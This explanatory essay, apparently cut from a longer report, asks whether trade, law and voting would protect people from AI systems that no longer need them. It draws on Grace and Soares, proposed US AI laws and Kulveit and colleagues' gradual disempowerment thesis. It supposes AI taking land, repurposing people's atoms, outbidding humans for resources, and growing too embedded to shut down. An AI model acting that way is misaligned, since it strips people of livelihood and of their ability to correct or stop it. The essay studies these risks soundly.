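Ants could do many jobs that people would pay for, such as clearing pipes, cleaning the outsides of skyscrapers and chasing other insects off crops. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, and Grace guesses they would work for about $5. Judging by how quickly a colony strips a small carcass, they could remove about 70 grams of scraps a day, which is probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. In the United States, people charge around $35 an hour for light cleaning.

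People don't trade with ants because they can't tell ants what to do or promise them anything in return. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise. If people could explain to ants that leaving the kitchen would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain. AI systems and people can already talk to each other, so Grace concludes that they would not face the barrier that prevents trade with ants.

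Grace concedes that people may be worse off than ants in another respect, because ants can do things that people can't, while AI might eventually do everything that people can. Even then, people could offer to get out of the way, which would save the AI the trouble of killing them. That offer would have some value to an AI that wanted one valley, but people would have nowhere to go if it eventually wanted all the land.

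Soares, partly replying to Grace, pointed to horses. People had been able to communicate with horses well enough to command them for thousands of years, but once cars and tractors took over their work, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from over 25 million in about 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Soares thinks cows are still numerous largely because people don't know how to turn the material in a cow into something more useful. A sufficiently capable AI could take people apart and use their atoms to build better trading partners.

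Whether trade protects people from an indifferent AI comes down to another inequality. The AI leaves them alone if

v > r − k

where v is the yearly value to the AI of what people sell it, after it has paid them, r is the yearly value of what it could make with the land and energy they live on, and k is the yearly cost of taking these from them. The horses' v fell to almost nothing when tractors arrived. For people, v falls as AI learns to do their jobs, r rises as it finds better uses for their land, and k falls as it grows stronger.

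The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. If a hectare of solar panels produces $21,000 worth of electricity a year, as in the earlier comparison with wheat, that much land would bring in about $4,200 a year before the cost of the panels. Someone who lived on wheat alone would need only about 0.06 hectares, which could produce about $1,300 worth of electricity a year. Most workers in rich countries earn far more than that today. But if an AI could do a worker's job for $500 a year, no employer would pay a person more, and those wages might not cover the rent on the wheat field. People could lose their food supply this way even if the AI never broke a contract or stole anything.

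Being able to bargain does not guarantee protection either. European colonists and Native Americans traded furs and deerskins on a large scale, and Massachusetts for a time accepted wampum (shell beads) as legal currency. Colonists still took most of the land, because they wanted it more than they wanted the trade and became strong enough to take it.

### Land, law and votes

Law can protect people whose work is no longer worth anything to an AI. A horse replaced by a tractor had no claim to its pasture, but people own much of the land that an AI would want to build on, and they could get richer if the price of that land rose. The owner of a wheat field could lease it to a solar company and live on the rent, as long as somebody still grew food and the courts still enforced the lease. Most people own no farmland, but governments could tax landowners and AI companies and share out the money.

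People can also foresee the harm and write rules against it long before they would need to fight. In November 2026 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), outlined a possible US law on the most advanced AI. The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators who work inside the companies. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and how fast the most advanced models progress. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help improve the next one, compared with Anthropic's voluntary 14 days, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. A separate proposal, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would let the government block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

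A bipartisan bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). All of these are still proposals. US legislation on AI has largely stalled, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), although that could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

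Voters have moved faster to limit data centres, which many Americans blame for higher electricity bills. By 13 November 2026, they had decided 47 ballot measures on data centres that year. McCauley counts 46 that limited development and one that favoured it. Canary Media's *Voters gave a big middle finger to data centers* (2026) reports that voters approved dozens of measures against data centres in the November elections alone.

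These votes are good evidence that people can still stop AI projects, but each one protects only one place. A company that can't build in one county can try another county or country. A town that refuses a data centre may keep its farmland, but it would still be exposed to waste heat or carbon dioxide released elsewhere.

Limiting the total would take national laws and agreements between countries, and every government has some reason to wait for others to act first. Amodei thinks pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

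Laws also take time. If a legislature needed two years to agree on a limit, an industry growing by 30% a year would be about 1.7 times as large by then. One that doubled every month would have doubled 24 times, unless it ran out of materials first. Proposals to slow AI development are therefore more important than they might seem, because they would apply while regulators had only a few companies and their computers to deal with, before machines had built factories all over the world.

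Shutting a model down is easiest while a country can do without it. As people automate more of the economy, a shutdown could become too dangerous to attempt. Few officials would hesitate to switch off a chatbot for a week, but if the same model ran the hospitals, the power grid and the food deliveries, turning it off might kill more people than leaving it on.

### How people could lose control without a takeover

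Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both depend on human work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that once AI can do the work, voting and buying will also lose much of their influence. No AI would have to plan this. Companies would replace workers because AI was cheaper or better, and governments would do the same to keep up with other governments.

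In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If machines did the work, most of that pay would stop, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. People might still live well for a while on investments or state support, even as a growing share of the economy served machines.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated army might not refuse. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that runs on AI with "rentier states", which are funded by oil revenue or similar income. Such states tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they don't depend on their taxes.

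People who lose influence in one area find it harder to keep influence in others. Companies that profit from AI can use the money to lobby against restrictions on it. AI systems might also produce most of what people read and watch, which would affect what they demand from politicians. If the state supported everyone who had lost their job, it would gain power over them just as it stopped needing their taxes. In the extreme case, AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and markets might stop supplying what people need to survive, as in Critch and Tsimerman's story of the abandoned farms. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

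People might notice that they are being displaced and vote to stop it. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found large amounts of oil in 1969 and has remained one. But Norway needs Norwegians to run its ministries, police and army, so its example is weak evidence about a state that could run without any of its citizens.

Another weakness of gradual scenarios is the assumption that AI keeps advancing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that these scenarios combine a slow loss of human power with uninterrupted technological progress. A financial crash, a war or a popular revolt against data centres could interrupt that progress. The interruption would help people only if they used the time to secure their position, since companies could otherwise resume development.

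Even complete disempowerment would not kill anyone by itself. Gorillas have no say over their future and still exist. But people would then have no way to stop AI industry if it later spread across their farmland or overheated the planet. Their survival would depend on whether the AI systems, or whoever controlled them, cared enough to spare them.

Habitat loss also comes from many small, lawful decisions. Suppose a county lets each applicant drain 1% of the marsh that remains. No single permit does much harm, but after 100 permits only 37% of the marsh is left, and after 230 only 10%. An official who judged each application separately might approve them all. Similarly, a company that replaces its clerks with AI, or a ministry that automates one more office, can point out that the change saves money and makes little difference on its own.

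Unlike birds whose marsh is being drained, people can use money and influence to oppose a project that threatens them. But people who lose their jobs or sell their land to make way for machines also lose some of the money and influence they would need to oppose the next project. They could lose most of their large advantage over the birds before they were in any physical danger.

A county can protect a marsh better by setting how much of it must stay wet than by judging each permit separately. Limiting automation or the land used for machines would also require measuring the total. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. But people might see little reason to set limits while their pay is still rising, which is when they would have the most power to do so. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present,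 wages rise for a time as automation spreads, then collapse before machines can do every task.
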